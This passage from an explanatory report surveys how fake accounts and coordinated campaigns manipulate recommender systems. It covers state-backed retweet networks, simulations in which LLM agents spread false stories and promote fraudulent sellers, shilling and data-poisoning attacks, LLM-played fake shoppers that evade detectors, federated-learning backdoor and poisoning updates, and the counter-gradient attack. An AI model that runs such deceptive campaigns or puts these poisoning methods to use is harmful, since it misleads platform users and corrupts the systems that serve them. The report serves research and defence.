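The second method uses a network of who retweeted whom over a longer period. For state-backed campaigns whose accounts the platform had identified, the researchers simulated a message that started from the campaign's accounts and had a 30% chance of passing along each link. They compared its reach with that of a message from the same number of accounts in the network's densely connected core. In most of the Iranian campaigns, and in those from Ecuador and Cuba, the campaign's accounts reached more people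 than the core accounts. Russian, Chinese and Thai campaigns generally did worse. The number of accounts explained little of the difference, so their position in the network probably mattered more.

The method does not seem to explain why these results look contradictory. When Di Marco and colleagues built cascades from the state-backed networks and applied the first method, most of the scores were high. The British accounts may have been less effective, or may not have belonged to a campaign. The researchers had identified them only by their similar behavior, and some could have been genuine party activists.

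The state-backed accounts' good positions also show only potential influence, because the model leaves out the recommender and assumes that every message is equally interesting to everyone. The dataset consists of the campaigns' accounts plus other users who posted on the same topics, so the campaigns may look more central than they were on Twitter as a whole.

### Campaigns run by simulated AI agents

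Simulations of inauthentic accounts predate current AI models. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (2019), for instance, used a minimal model of a sharing network. In newer simulations, language models generate each account's actions based on the posts it receives.

In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) put 100 malicious agents among 900 ordinary ones and counted how often the ordinary agents liked or reposted false stories. Malicious agents that watched and imitated each other did more harm than a group that took orders from a leader, apparently because they tried a wider range of approaches. The same was true in a simulated online shop, where the agents promoted fraudulent sellers.

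Larger groups had more effect, but each additional agent added less. In the introduction, Ren and colleagues report that a single malicious agent reduced the spread of misinformation, but in the results section they describe a steady rise in spread as the number of agents grew from one to 100. Warning labels slowed the spread most, though the simulated platform labelled every false post without a mistake. Bans had less effect, and the accuracy of the detector used for bans fell from 94.7% to 91.3% during the simulation as the remaining agents changed their behaviour.

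*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller simulation in which ten agents promoted a political candidate to 40 others. When the ten learned who their teammates were, ordinary agents shared each campaign post an average of 1.02 times, up from 0.75. The average reached 1.19 when the team also voted on strategy. Comments stayed at about one for every three posts, and the audience became no more diverse. Teammates' posts made up 96% of the team's own shares, up from 82% before the agents knew who was on the team.

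*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated far more agents, with 1,000 campaign agents among 10,000 civilians in its main experiments. About half the civilians had some contact with a campaign account, but few passed its content on. In terms of the toy recommender, the campaign had a large first round and almost no second. The civilians' beliefs also shifted slightly, but the shift followed a formula the researchers had chosen, so it isn't evidence about real opinions.

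### What the simulations leave out

None of these simulations includes the full ranking rules of a real platform, because companies keep important parts of those rules secret. Ren and colleagues used an open-source simulator that recommends posts by interest and popularity. CoSimRec's feedback recommender is a formula with a handful of terms. CoSimRec's results for different recommenders show that such details can determine whether a campaign reaches almost nobody or takes up nearly half of everyone's recommendations.

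Platforms also act against fake accounts in ways that the simulations mostly omit. CoSimRec's coordinated accounts could stay active for all 30 steps, whereas the accounts that Linvill found posting about data centres made two or three posts each before X suspended them. Some simulations include bans or warning labels, but not the mixture of automatic checks, human review and legal action that a real Operator may face.

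What real people like is the hardest thing to reproduce, and it can greatly affect the outcome. In the toy calculation, a video that died out at a response rate of 2% kept spreading at 15%. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), which models the effects of changes to social media feeds, acknowledges that only deployment can establish whether real users would respond as predicted.

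As a partial check, Li and colleagues replaced their formula for users' reactions with a model fitted to real clicks on news. The campaign's gain in recommendation places rose from 8.5 to 10.2 percentage points. But the new model predicted people's tastes poorly. Given one article a user had clicked and one they had not, it would rate the clicked one higher only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

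## How many accounts does it take to move a trained recommender?

Researchers have changed a trained recommender's suggestions with as few as five fake accounts, though in other experiments 300 reached hardly any users. Much of the difference comes from how much genuine data the recommender already has about the targeted item. Platform size probably matters too, and most of these experiments used datasets with fewer than 35,000 users.

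This kind of manipulation is called a shilling attack, after the shill who poses as a customer to attract business for a seller. An Operator creates fake user profiles, each a list of ratings or other actions, so that a recommender trained on them will promote or demote a chosen item. Shilling is a form of data poisoning, which means supplying training data to change what a model learns.

The usual measure of success is the hit ratio:

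hit ratio = real users who have the item in their list of recommendations ÷ all real users

Suppose a site recommends a list of ten films to each of its 10,000 real users, and a certain film is on 20 of those lists. Its hit ratio is 0.2%. If fake accounts raise that to 1%, the film appears on 80 more lists.

### Random, average and bandwagon profiles

Lam and Riedl described two basic kinds of fake profile in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004). Many recommenders of that period suggested items liked by people whose past ratings resembled the user's. A fake account that rated only the promoted item would resemble nobody, so it also had to rate other items. The classic profiles all give the promoted item the top rating and differ in how they rate the others.

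A random profile rates random items, with scores scattered around the site-wide average. An average profile gives each item a score close to that item's own average, so it agrees with more real users, but the operator has to know those averages. A bandwagon profile adds top ratings for very popular items. Many real users have rated these items too, so the fake account has something in common with many of them, and anyone can find out which items are popular.

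### Profiles chosen by calculation

The classic profiles are not tailored to how a particular recommender learns. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2016), Li, Wang and colleagues chose fake ratings by solving an optimisation problem. They attacked matrix factorisation, aiming to change the recommender's predicted ratings for everything a user had not yet rated. Later researchers concentrated on the lists that users see. They looked for the ratings that would produce the highest hit ratio from a fixed number of fake accounts, each allowed to rate only a few items. Checking every combination was impractical because each would require retraining the recommender, so they used gradients to estimate how small changes in the fake ratings would affect real users' recommendations.

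A 2018 attack of this kind targeted graph-based recommenders, which treat ratings as links between users and items and suggest items that a random walk along the links often reaches. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, asked the same question about matrix factorisation. They aimed the fake ratings at the 400 real users with the most influence on the item's predicted score, which usually worked better than aiming at everyone. Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, used the same kind of optimisation against a recommender that adds a neural network to matrix factorisation.

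The table gives the average hit ratio of randomly chosen items in lists of ten recommendations. In every row, the attacker knew the recommender's design and settings and had all the real users' ratings. Fake users are given as a percentage of real users.

| Recommender | Dataset | Real users | Real ratings per item | Hit ratio before | With 1% fake users | With 5% fake users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
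| Graph-based | Amazon video | 5,073 | 4.5 | 0.19% | 6.3% | 30% |
| Graph-based | MovieLens films, small | 943 | 59 | 0.22% | 0.69% | 1.7% |
| Matrix factorisation | Amazon music | 8,844 | 5.7 | 0.17% | 26% | 60% |
| Matrix factorisation | Yelp businesses | 11,534 | 20 | 0.15% | 44% | 68% |
| Neural network | MovieLens films, small | 943 | 59 | 0.25% | 0.46% | 1.5% |
| Neural network | Last.fm artists | 701 | 23 | 0.24% | 0.68% | 2.4% |
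| Neural network | MovieLens films, large | 6,040 | 270 | 0.17% | Not tested | 0.99% |

The effect of each fake account varied widely between datasets. On Yelp, a 1% share of fake users, about 115 accounts, put a business into the lists of roughly 5,100 more people, or 44 for each fake account. On the large MovieLens dataset, a 5% share, 302 accounts, put a film into the lists of about 50 more people, or one for every six fake accounts.

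The number of real ratings per item helps explain this. An average business in the Yelp data had 20 ratings, so 115 perfect scores would far outnumber the real ones. An average film in the large MovieLens dataset had 270, so adding 302 only about doubled the total. The Yelp and MovieLens experiments also used different recommenders, which could explain part of the gap. But the graph-based experiments used the same recommender and method on two datasets, and the hit ratio with 1% fake users was still nine times higher for Amazon video than for MovieLens. Huang and colleagues also found the neural recommender easier to move on Last.fm, where users and items had fewer interactions, and suggested the same reason.

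Optimised profiles had the largest relative advantage when there were few fake accounts. With 0.3% fake users on Yelp, Fang and colleagues reached a hit ratio of 6.4%, against 2.6% for the better of two earlier methods. With 1% fake users, the hit ratios were 44% and 42%. In the graph-based experiment on Amazon video, random profiles reached 27% with 5% fake users, close to the 30% for optimised ones. But for obscure films in the small MovieLens dataset, random profiles left the hit ratio at zero, while optimised profiles raised it to 1.3%.

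In one test, limiting the attacker's knowledge of the platform made little difference. When Huang and colleagues gave the attacker only 30% of the ratings in the large MovieLens dataset, the hit ratio with 5% fake users fell from 0.99% to 0.92%. A simple defence had more effect. Fang and colleagues trained a detector on examples of fake and genuine users, removed the accounts it flagged and retrained the recommender. On Yelp, this cut the hit ratio from 23% to 4.7% with 0.5% fake users, but only from 68% to 45% with 5%. The detector had learned from 800 fake users made by the same attack, and a platform would rarely have such examples.

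### Language models as fake users

A profile made only of numbers doesn't help an Operator on a site where people also write reviews. In *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play fake shoppers, each with its own character and tastes, who rated and reviewed Amazon products. The fake shoppers could not see the real users' ratings. There were 5% as many fake shoppers as real users, who numbered 3,441 for books, 2,700 for car products and 880 for pet supplies.

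On recommenders that use only ratings, the agents' improvement over classic profiles was uneven. With one type of matrix factorisation, the agents achieved a hit ratio of 6.2% for car products, compared with 3.2% for the best classic method. For books, both achieved 18.9%, and for pet supplies a classic method did better, with 11.6% compared with the agents' 9.3%. With a second recommender, the agents did best on all three datasets. Gu and colleagues did not report the hit ratios before the attack, so these figures show which method did better but not how far it moved the items. They did report the change in predicted ratings. With the first recommender, the agents raised the predicted ratings of promoted books by an average of 0.74 points, compared with 0.65 for the best classic method.

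Recommenders that also used reviews were much harder to move. The agents did better in five of six comparisons, but their hit ratio never exceeded 2.7%. These recommenders also had a different design from the other two, so the reviews may not be the reason. In all the tests, people with few past interactions tended to be the easiest to influence, probably because the recommender had less data for estimating their tastes.

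The agents in that experiment worked separately. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) put a group of agents under a coordinating agent that changed the plan during the campaign. For unpopular films in the small MovieLens dataset, the group raised the hit ratio under matrix factorisation from 0.18% to 4.0%, compared with 1.4% for the best earlier method. In ten tests on recommenders that learn embeddings, the group's hit ratio ranged from 0.8% to 4.0% and was always at least 2.5 times that of the best earlier method. The researchers did not state the share of fake users behind these figures, although a separate test covered shares from 0.5% to 3%.

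The advantage was much smaller in another comparison, where the agent methods being compared all ran on the same language model. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the coordinated group reached 4.2% and the better of two earlier agent methods reached 3.5%. With Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the figures were 2.2% and 1.9%. The earlier method with Claude therefore beat the coordinated group with Gemma, so better language models may matter at least as much as better coordination.

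Claims about avoiding detection depend heavily on the detector. Gu and colleagues tried two detectors and found that both did worse against their agents than against classic profiles. Nguyen and colleagues tested an agent method by Gu's team against five other detectors, which caught 75% to 91% of its fake users but only 26% to 35% of the coordinated group. The detectors' overall accuracy against that group was 40% or lower, which is odd because reversing their answers would have made them more accurate. The hit ratios also assume that the platform took no action against the accounts the detectors flagged.

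Newer detectors have regained some of the lost performance. Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) combined the text of reviews with their timing and the links between users and items in *TH-GNN*. Against agents like Gu's, their detector had an average F1 score of 0.825, compared with 0.716 for the best text-only detector. An F1 score balances missed fakes against false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

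### Fans who add a song to their playlists

Real people can also agree to change a recommender's training data. This is an example of algorithmic collective action, in which people coordinate the data they give a platform so that its algorithm treats them, or someone they support, better. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, examined what would happen if fans of a little-known artist each added the same song to their existing playlists.

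No fans took part in the experiment. The researchers edited randomly chosen playlists from a public Spotify dataset of one million, then used the data to train a recommender that the streaming service Deezer has deployed to its users. The recommender receives the beginning of a playlist and suggests songs to follow. To measure what the fans would get for their effort, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner defined amplification:

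amplification = increase in the share of test playlists that receive the song ÷ share of training playlists that the fans edited

Suppose the fans edit 200 of the million playlists, or 0.02%. The best strategy gave groups of that size an average amplification of 22.8. The song was new, so its share of recommendations rose from zero to 0.02% × 22.8, or about 0.46%. At that rate, about 46 of 10,000 test playlists would receive the song, compared with two at an amplification of 1.

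The result depended on where in each playlist the song went. Small groups did best when they put it where the training data contained little competing evidence about what should come next. When a group of the same size put the song in random positions, the amplification was zero. For larger groups that edited 0.1% of playlists, random positions gave an average amplification of 3.4, which varied a great deal between runs, while the best strategy gave 16.4.

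With this strategy, larger groups got less amplification, even though the song's total audience rose. Amplification fell to 10.7 when the group controlled 0.2% of playlists, but the song reached 2.1% of test playlists. A second strategy worked better for large groups. Its amplification rose with group size and was about 10 when the group controlled 2% of playlists, enough to reach a fifth of all listeners.

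These figures assume that the fans know how common every song is in the training data, which only the platform would know exactly. When the fans used public play counts instead, a group with 1% of the playlists kept more than 85% of its amplification, while a group with 0.1% kept about half. The effect also requires the recommender to have learned its training data well, and stopping the training early weakened it. Listeners lost little, because the song seldom replaced one that suited them, and no other artist lost much more than the rest.

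Amplification can also measure the effect of shilling attacks. If every real user has one list, amplification is the number of extra people reached per fake account. It was 44 for the Yelp attack with 1% fake users and 0.16 for the attack on the large MovieLens dataset. The fans' 22.8 falls between them, but the recommenders and data differ too much for a close comparison.

The training data would look the same if one person owned all 200 playlists. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledged that individuals with many playlists could misuse the method. But an Operator would need to fake what the fans already have, a collection of playlists that real people put together over several years. The company may also welcome the fans' success. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, modelled users who jointly promote an item that a recommender has been suppressing. Under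 common assumptions about the recommender's objective, an effective campaign also improved its performance on that objective.

### From test data to live platforms

On a platform with a million users, 1% means 10,000 fake accounts. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *IndirectAD* that this makes many published attacks look impractical, and tested much smaller shares. Their method promotes an item by associating it with another that the intended audience is more likely to accept. On Amazon book data, ten fake accounts (0.1%) raised the hit ratio from zero to 1.14% under one form of matrix factorisation, and five raised it to 0.38%. An earlier attack had no effect with either number of accounts.

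Those percentages are for a group of readers that the attacker chose in advance, and for lists of twenty books instead of ten. The group was also small, probably about 1,050 readers, since all its hit ratios are multiples of 1/1,050. If so, ten fake accounts put the book in the lists of twelve people, and five accounts put it in the lists of four.

It is unclear how such results scale to larger platforms. If the effect depends on the share of users who are fake, 0.05% of the 400 million daily users on the platform that *UniFormer* describes would be 200,000 accounts, as many as in the whole bot farm that X reported. In CoSimRec, the effect shrank when the platform grew and the campaign did not, which suggests that size offers some protection. But if the effect depends on the ratio of fake to real ratings for the same item, a few hundred accounts could be enough to affect a new video on a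 platform of any size. The experiments in the table cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because none of them held the item's real ratings constant while the platform grew.

An attacker would also know less about most live platforms. Amazon and Yelp publish their users' reviews, so Huang and colleagues could reasonably assume that an attacker might collect them. A short-video app does not publish what each person watched and for how long. Gu's agents got results without seeing anyone's ratings, so keeping such data private reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. The recommender Deezer deployed is the closest of these to a live system, but the researchers trained it on Spotify playlists from 2010 to 2017 and tested it offline.

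Most of the experiments also put fake profiles directly into the training data. A real Operator has to register the accounts and keep them active, and the platform may remove them before it next trains the recommender. Mao and colleagues said that using fewer accounts does not get around bot detection or registration costs, and that they had tested only the effect on the recommender. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier attack that worked on YouTube, Amazon and Google, but it used no Sybil accounts and instead planted false activity in the histories of real users. This changed what those users saw and would be hard to do on a large scale.

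Researchers often say that rare items are easier to promote than popular ones, and this is true of the proportional change. Huang and colleagues reported that adding 35 fake accounts to 701 real Last.fm users, or 5%, got unpopular artists recommended to about 52.6 times more people. On average, an artist went from less than one person's list to about 11. They thought unpopular items rise so sharply because few similar items compete with them.

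Promoting a rare item can reach fewer additional people than promoting a popular one. When Mao and colleagues used ten fake accounts to promote books to a random third of users, the hit ratio rose by 0.3 percentage points for bestsellers, from 0.67% to 0.97%, and by 0.15 points for books in the less popular half, from zero. A bestseller may need only a small push to be recommended because it is already near the top of many people's lists, while an obscure book starts much further down.

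All these hit ratios describe recommendations immediately after training, before anyone has reacted to them. For an obscure item, people's reactions may matter more than the first few places on their lists, because those reactions can determine whether the item keeps spreading after the fake activity stops, as in the toy recommender.

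## What decides how strongly an account moves a learning model?

An account moves a model most when its data differ from what the model predicted, when its actions carry a lot of weight in training, and when other accounts push the model in the same direction. These factors help explain why fake accounts had such different effects in the shilling experiments.

### The gradient of one like

Call a user's list of numbers *p* and an item's list *q*, so that matrix factorisation predicts a response of *p·q*. If the real response is *r*, the squared-error loss is

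loss = (*p·q* − *r*)²

Two slopes make up the gradient. As in the one-number model, the loss changes with the prediction at a rate of twice the error, where the error is *p·q* − *r*. The prediction in turn changes with each number in *q* at a rate equal to the number in the same position of *p*. Multiplying the two gives

gradient for *q* = 2 × error × *p*

The gradient therefore lies along the user's own list, and its amplitude is

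amplitude = 2 × size of the error × length of *p*

where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers.

The model predicted 0.5 for how the cooking fan, with the list (0.9, 0.1), would respond to the new video, with the list (0.5, 0.5). The fan liked the video, so the correct value was 1. The gradient was therefore (−0.9, −0.1), with an amplitude of about 0.91.

If the fan could like the video again after one training step at a learning rate of 0.1, the model would predict 0.58 and the amplitude would drop to 0.76. A Sybil account that keeps sending the same signal has less and less effect on the item, because the model's prediction gets closer to that signal.

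An account with a short list can have a weak pull even when its like is surprising. A new account's list may be very short, since many models start new users with small random numbers. If the list is (0.1, −0.1), the model predicts 0 for the video, so a like from this account is twice as surprising as one from the fan, but its amplitude is only 0.28. A long list doesn't guarantee a strong pull either. If the fan's list were twice as long, (1.8, 0.2), the model would already predict 1 and the like would change nothing.

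On an ordinary platform, the recommender learns *p* from what the account does, so an Operator cannot choose it directly. The other ratings in a shilling profile determine the direction of *p*.

A platform can also give some actions more weight than others in the loss. If a share has three times the weight of a click, the same error on a share produces three times the gradient. An account's total weight grows with its number of actions if the loss sums them, but if the loss averages each account's actions, a hundred clicks have no more weight than one.

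Other loss functions put a ceiling on surprise. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective*, used a common one that compares pairs of items, one that the user chose and one that they did not. For each pair, the amplitude for the chosen item is

amplitude = (1 − *s*) × length of *p*

where *s* is the probability that the model gave to the correct order. The first factor can never exceed 1, however wrong the model was. With squared error there is no such ceiling, unless the platform limits the responses that users can give.

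### When many accounts push together

A hundred gradients of amplitude 1 add up to 100 if they all point the same way. If they point in random directions, they mostly cancel and the total is about 10, the square root of 100. By the same rule, 10,000 accounts with unrelated tastes produce a total of about 100, which a hundred coordinated accounts can match.

When thousands of real people like the same video, their gradients also point in similar directions and easily outweigh those of a hundred fake accounts. The Operator's advantage is greatest where real users disagree or have not yet expressed a view.

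Real users' ratings also oppose the fake ones more strongly as the model's prediction moves away from them. In the earlier film example, ten fake ratings of 5 join ninety real ratings of 3. The prediction starts at 3, so the real ratings have gradients of zero and nothing opposes the fake ones. At 3.2, each fake rating pulls the prediction up with a gradient of size 3.6, and each real rating pulls it down with a gradient of size 0.4. Each group's total is then 36, so the two cancel and the prediction stops moving.

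This contest takes place separately for each item, because in matrix factorisation an item's list receives gradients mainly from users who have interacted with it. Zhang and colleagues applied this to a dataset from the games shop Steam, where 97% of the games had fewer than 200 interactions. If 5% of all accounts were fake, there would be 197 of them, enough to match or outnumber the real users of almost every game. The shilling experiments left open whether the number of real ratings or the size of the platform matters more, and for a single item's list it seems to be the number of real ratings.

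### A thousand honest users and ten fake ones

A very simple learning system learns one number by averaging what its users report. Suppose 1,000 honest users report numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the mean is 0. An operator with ten fake accounts wants to move it to 1. If each fake account reports *x*, the new mean is 10*x* ÷ 1,010, so each must report 101.

| Fake accounts | Number each must report to move the mean to 1 |
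|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 |
| 10 | 101 |
| 100 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 2 |

If the system takes the mean of all reports, the Operator can make up for having few accounts by reporting larger values. But if the system rejects values outside the range −1 to 1, ten accounts can move the mean only to about 0.01, and no number of accounts can move it all the way to 1.

Training much larger models also depends on averages. The loss adds up how badly the model fits each user's data, so every training step requires the sum or mean of the users' gradients. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) therefore argued in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* that training a large model securely is unlikely to be easier than securely estimating a mean when some reports are false.

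They also explained why honest gradients vary so much. People really do disagree, for example about how to complete the sentence "the greatest tennis player of all time is". Each person also supplies little data compared with the size of the model. If a model has *d* parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a user supplies *m* data points, the user's average gradient typically misses the value that unlimited data would give by

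typical distance = σ × √(*d* ÷ *m*)

where σ is the spread of a single data point's gradient in each parameter. With a million parameters and 100 data points, the distance is 100σ. In language data, the sizes of the gradients also follow a power law, meaning that a few are far larger than the rest. A system therefore can't assume that the account with the largest gradient is fake.

### Updates of any size

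An account can't submit a rating of 101 on a site that accepts ratings from 1 to 5, but it might be able to submit a similarly extreme value in federated learning, in which users' devices send model updates to a server instead of raw data. In each round, the server sends the current model to some of the devices, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the change, and the server combines the changes, usually by averaging them. Google has used this method to predict the next word on its phone keyboard, Gboard. The server never sees the data, so it can't recalculate an update to check it. Researchers use the term "Byzantine client" for a client that may send anything.

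In some of the earliest attacks, the attacker trained a copy of the model to misbehave on certain inputs, a flaw known as a backdoor, and multiplied the resulting update so that averaging would not dilute it. If 1,000 clients take part, an update multiplied by 1,000 comes out of the average at its original size.

In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) tested an attack meant to ruin a model rather than promote anything. Fake clients with no real data sent updates that pulled the shared model towards a fixed, useless one, and multiplied those updates by a million. When the server used a plain mean, ten fake clients among 1,000 real ones reduced the model to random guessing on all three datasets. Ten clients that sent greatly enlarged random noise did the same, so the size of the updates alone was enough to ruin the model under a mean.

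The direction of the updates mattered once the server discarded the most extreme values. On a dataset of shopping records, 100 fake clients that kept pushing towards the same useless model cut accuracy by 32%, while random noise and one other simple method cut it by 4% at most. Cao and Gong suspected that the weaker methods pushed the model in different directions from round to round.

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) measured this effect in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* by recording whether the fake clients tried to raise or lower each parameter, and how often that direction changed between rounds. Even under Cao and Gong's method, the direction reversed for more than 35% of the parameters from one round to the next. Under another method, it reversed for only about 10% in roughly the first 1,000 rounds, when the model made many errors. The rate later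 rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

As with accounts, a thousand equal pushes in one direction move a model 1,000 steps, while a thousand in random directions move it about 32. Xie and colleagues therefore chose a random direction at the start and kept to it. They added 240 fake clients to 1,200 real ones and tested the attack on five datasets with nine ways of combining updates, eight of them designed as defences. The error rate rose by 16 to 91 percentage points, and in 29 of the 45 combinations the model did little or no better than guessing. Their method also adjusted the size of the updates during training, so keeping to one direction may not explain the whole effect.

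Pushing a model in a random direction is enough to sabotage it, because a model that moves far enough in almost any direction stops working. An Operator who wants to promote a video has to push in one particular direction and leave the rest of the recommender working, or people will stop using it.

### Fake users in federated recommenders

Federated recommenders keep each user's list of numbers on that user's device and the items' lists on a server. Devices download the items' lists and send back gradients for them. In *Manipulating Federated Recommender Systems* (2023), Yuan, Nguyen and colleagues added fake users to two such recommenders to promote the least popular items.

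The experiments used a MovieLens dataset with 6,040 real users and an Amazon music dataset with 16,566. Adding about 0.1% fake users, six to MovieLens and 16 to Amazon, put the promoted items into every real user's top five within three rounds. With one of the two recommenders, two fake users were enough for MovieLens and four for Amazon.

The fake users had no information about real people's tastes, so the researchers aimed the gradients at imaginary users with random histories. This worked because the recommenders suggested largely the same popular items to everyone. On MovieLens, nine of the ten most popular items in the imaginary users' recommendations were also among the top ten for real users.

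The same number of fake users achieved nothing when they supplied only false data and did not alter their gradients. In the shilling experiments, on what appears to be the same MovieLens dataset, Huang and colleagues needed 302 fake accounts to get a film into the top ten for about 1% of users. Six accounts that send gradients therefore did far more than 302 that send ratings. The recommenders and promoted films were different, but the freedom to choose the gradient is probably the main reason. The server in Yuan's experiments also added the gradients together instead of averaging them, and few real users had interacted with the promoted items, which may also have contributed.

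Zhang and colleagues tried to stop federated recommenders from learning at all. They showed that when the server averages its clients' gradients, a single client that knows all the others' gradients can do this by sending the negative of their sum. In their experiments, 3% of the clients were malicious, and performance fell by 47% to 98%, depending on the dataset, the measure and the attacker's capabilities.

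On the Steam data, the recommender originally ranked a game the user had chosen in the top ten of about a hundred games 69% of the time. Clients that only swapped the labels on their data lowered this to 64%. Clients that sent the same random noise for every game, without knowing anyone else's gradients, lowered it to 3%, below the roughly 10% expected from picking games at random.

### Four ways to push harder

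*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) sorts poisoning attacks by how their gradients differ from clean ones in size and in direction. For an Operator with many accounts, the number of accounts and the number of rounds matter as well. A rough formula for their combined push is

total push = accounts × amplitude of each × agreement × rounds

Agreement is 1 when all the accounts push in the same direction and about 0.1 when a hundred of them push in random directions. The formula overstates the effect over many rounds because honest users counteract the accounts and later rounds may push in a different direction from earlier ones.

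Most of the published methods raise more than one of these quantities. The table lists them by the one that they illustrate best.

| Quantity raised | Published example | What the server must do for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude of each account | Enlarged updates, as in the early backdoor attacks and in Cao and Gong's experiments | Accept updates of any size |
| Number of accounts | Fake profiles in shilling attacks | Treat each account as a separate person |
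| Agreement between accounts | Yuan and colleagues' fake users, who all promoted the same items | Add up similar updates without giving them less weight |
| Persistence over rounds | Xie and colleagues' fixed direction | Keep accepting updates from the same group |

The first row does not apply to most of the platforms described so far. X and Kuaishou record what accounts do and calculate the gradients themselves, so an account can like a video but can't set the amplitude of the resulting gradient. An Operator would have to rely on the other three quantities, unless ordinary data can have the same effect as an arbitrary gradient.

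### Can ordinary data do the same?

In some systems it can, as Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*. They studied systems that give each user a personal model and also maintain a shared one. Training minimises the sum, over all users, of two terms:

loss = misfit between the personal model and the user's data + λ × (distance between the personal and shared models)²

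The number λ sets how tightly the system ties the personal models to the shared one. With this penalty, the shared model settles at the mean of the personal models, as in the example with 1,000 users.

A dishonest user could interfere at three points. In a data attack, the user invents data but otherwise follows the rules. In a model attack, the user sets their personal model to a fixed value of their choice. In a gradient attack, the user sends the server any gradient they like and can change it every round.

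The theorem concerns gradient attacks that converge, meaning that the gradients settle to a fixed value. If such an attack can bring the shared model to some target, then invented data can bring it as close to that target as the attacker wants, and the reverse is also true. This holds even though the gradient attack seems the most powerful because the user can react to what the system does.

The proof has two main steps. First, an honest user would report the gradient 2λ × (shared model − personal model). Any fixed gradient therefore corresponds to some personal model, and a user who holds their personal model at that value has the same final effect. Second, the user can get the system to learn that personal model by supplying enough data that agree with it. If the honest users have so much data that their personal models stay between −1 and 1, one account can bring the shared model to 1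 only by supplying data from which the system would learn a personal model of 1,001.

The theorem requires a constant learning rate and convex losses. With a convex loss, training can't get stuck at a point that only looks best compared with nearby ones. The system must also let any user who supplies enough honest data recover the model they prefer, whatever the other users do. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that personalised versions of linear and logistic regression, the standard methods for predicting a quantity and a yes-or-no answer, meet this last condition.

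That last condition is desirable because it means a system will eventually serve an active user well, even one with unusual tastes. But it gives the same power to an attacker, who can supply as much data as needed. The systems in the proof add up each user's data points instead of averaging them, so users who supply more data have more influence. The theorem doesn't cover services that limit how much data each account can contribute.

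The equivalence also means that known limits on any defence apply here. If *F* of *N* users are hostile, no method can guarantee to keep the shared model closer to the honest average than *F* ÷ (*N* − *F*) times the largest disagreement between honest users. With ten fake accounts and 1,000 honest users who differ by up to 2, that distance is 0.02. It is small here but grows with the disagreement between honest users, and once half the users are hostile, no method can guarantee any limit on how far the model ends up from the honest average.

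### Cancelling everyone else's gradients

Farhadkhani and colleagues also devised the counter-gradient attack, which needs very little information. After each round, the attacker sees how the shared model moved and subtracts their own contribution, which leaves the combined push of all the other users. The attacker assumes the others will push in much the same way in the next round, and sends a gradient that cancels their push and moves the model to the target. If the others are about to raise a number in the model by 2 and the attacker wants it to fall by 1, the attacker's gradient must lower it by 3.

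For convex, smooth losses with the squared penalty and a small enough learning rate, the attack provably brings the shared model exactly to the target. A single account is enough, however many honest users there are, because nothing limits the size of the gradient it can send.

The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with ten honest users who had 6,000 images each. One attacker tried to make the shared model read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, and succeeded. The same attack failed under a different penalty that limited how strongly any one user could influence the model.

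The researchers then turned the attack into a data attack. The attacker needed only 2,000 labelled images, compared with the honest users' 60,000, to make the shared model mislabel the digits in the same way. However, the attacker's images had pixel values outside the range that a real image can have, so a simple check could reject them. A version restricted to valid images was just as effective but needed far more data. The attacker was also one of only eleven users, a much larger share than an Operator could expect on a big platform.

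Most modern recommenders and language models use deep neural networks, to which the theorem does not directly apply. Two neurons in such a network can swap places without changing what the network does, so many different sets of parameters give the same model, and no single set can be recovered from the data. The theory does cover networks in which only the last layer is still learning, and the counter-gradient attack worked on such a network in a test with photographs.

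Later research has partly extended the result to deep networks. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, worked backwards from harmful gradients to data points that would produce them. In a worst-case setting, poisoning as little as 1% of the data reduced a neural network to random guessing.

*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) reports that arbitrary updates can still harm a model's performance on new examples more than poisoned data can. When *f* of *n* clients send arbitrary updates, the bound on the harm depends on √κ, where κ measures how far hostile clients can distort the result when the server combines updates. When they poison their data instead, the bound depends on *f* ÷ (*n* − *f*). If κ were equal to that ratio, ten hostile clients among 1,010 would make these terms 0.1 for arbitrary updates and 0.01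 for poisoned data. This does not contradict the theorem by Farhadkhani and colleagues, because that theorem is about where an attacker with unlimited data can move the shared model.

A client that supplies only data can have less influence than one that sends its own gradients, because some gradients can't be produced by any data. For example, if part of a model outputs the larger of two numbers, its slope with respect to either number is always 0 or 1. No data can produce a slope of 50 there, but a client that sends its own gradients can report that value.

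### How realistic are these attacks?

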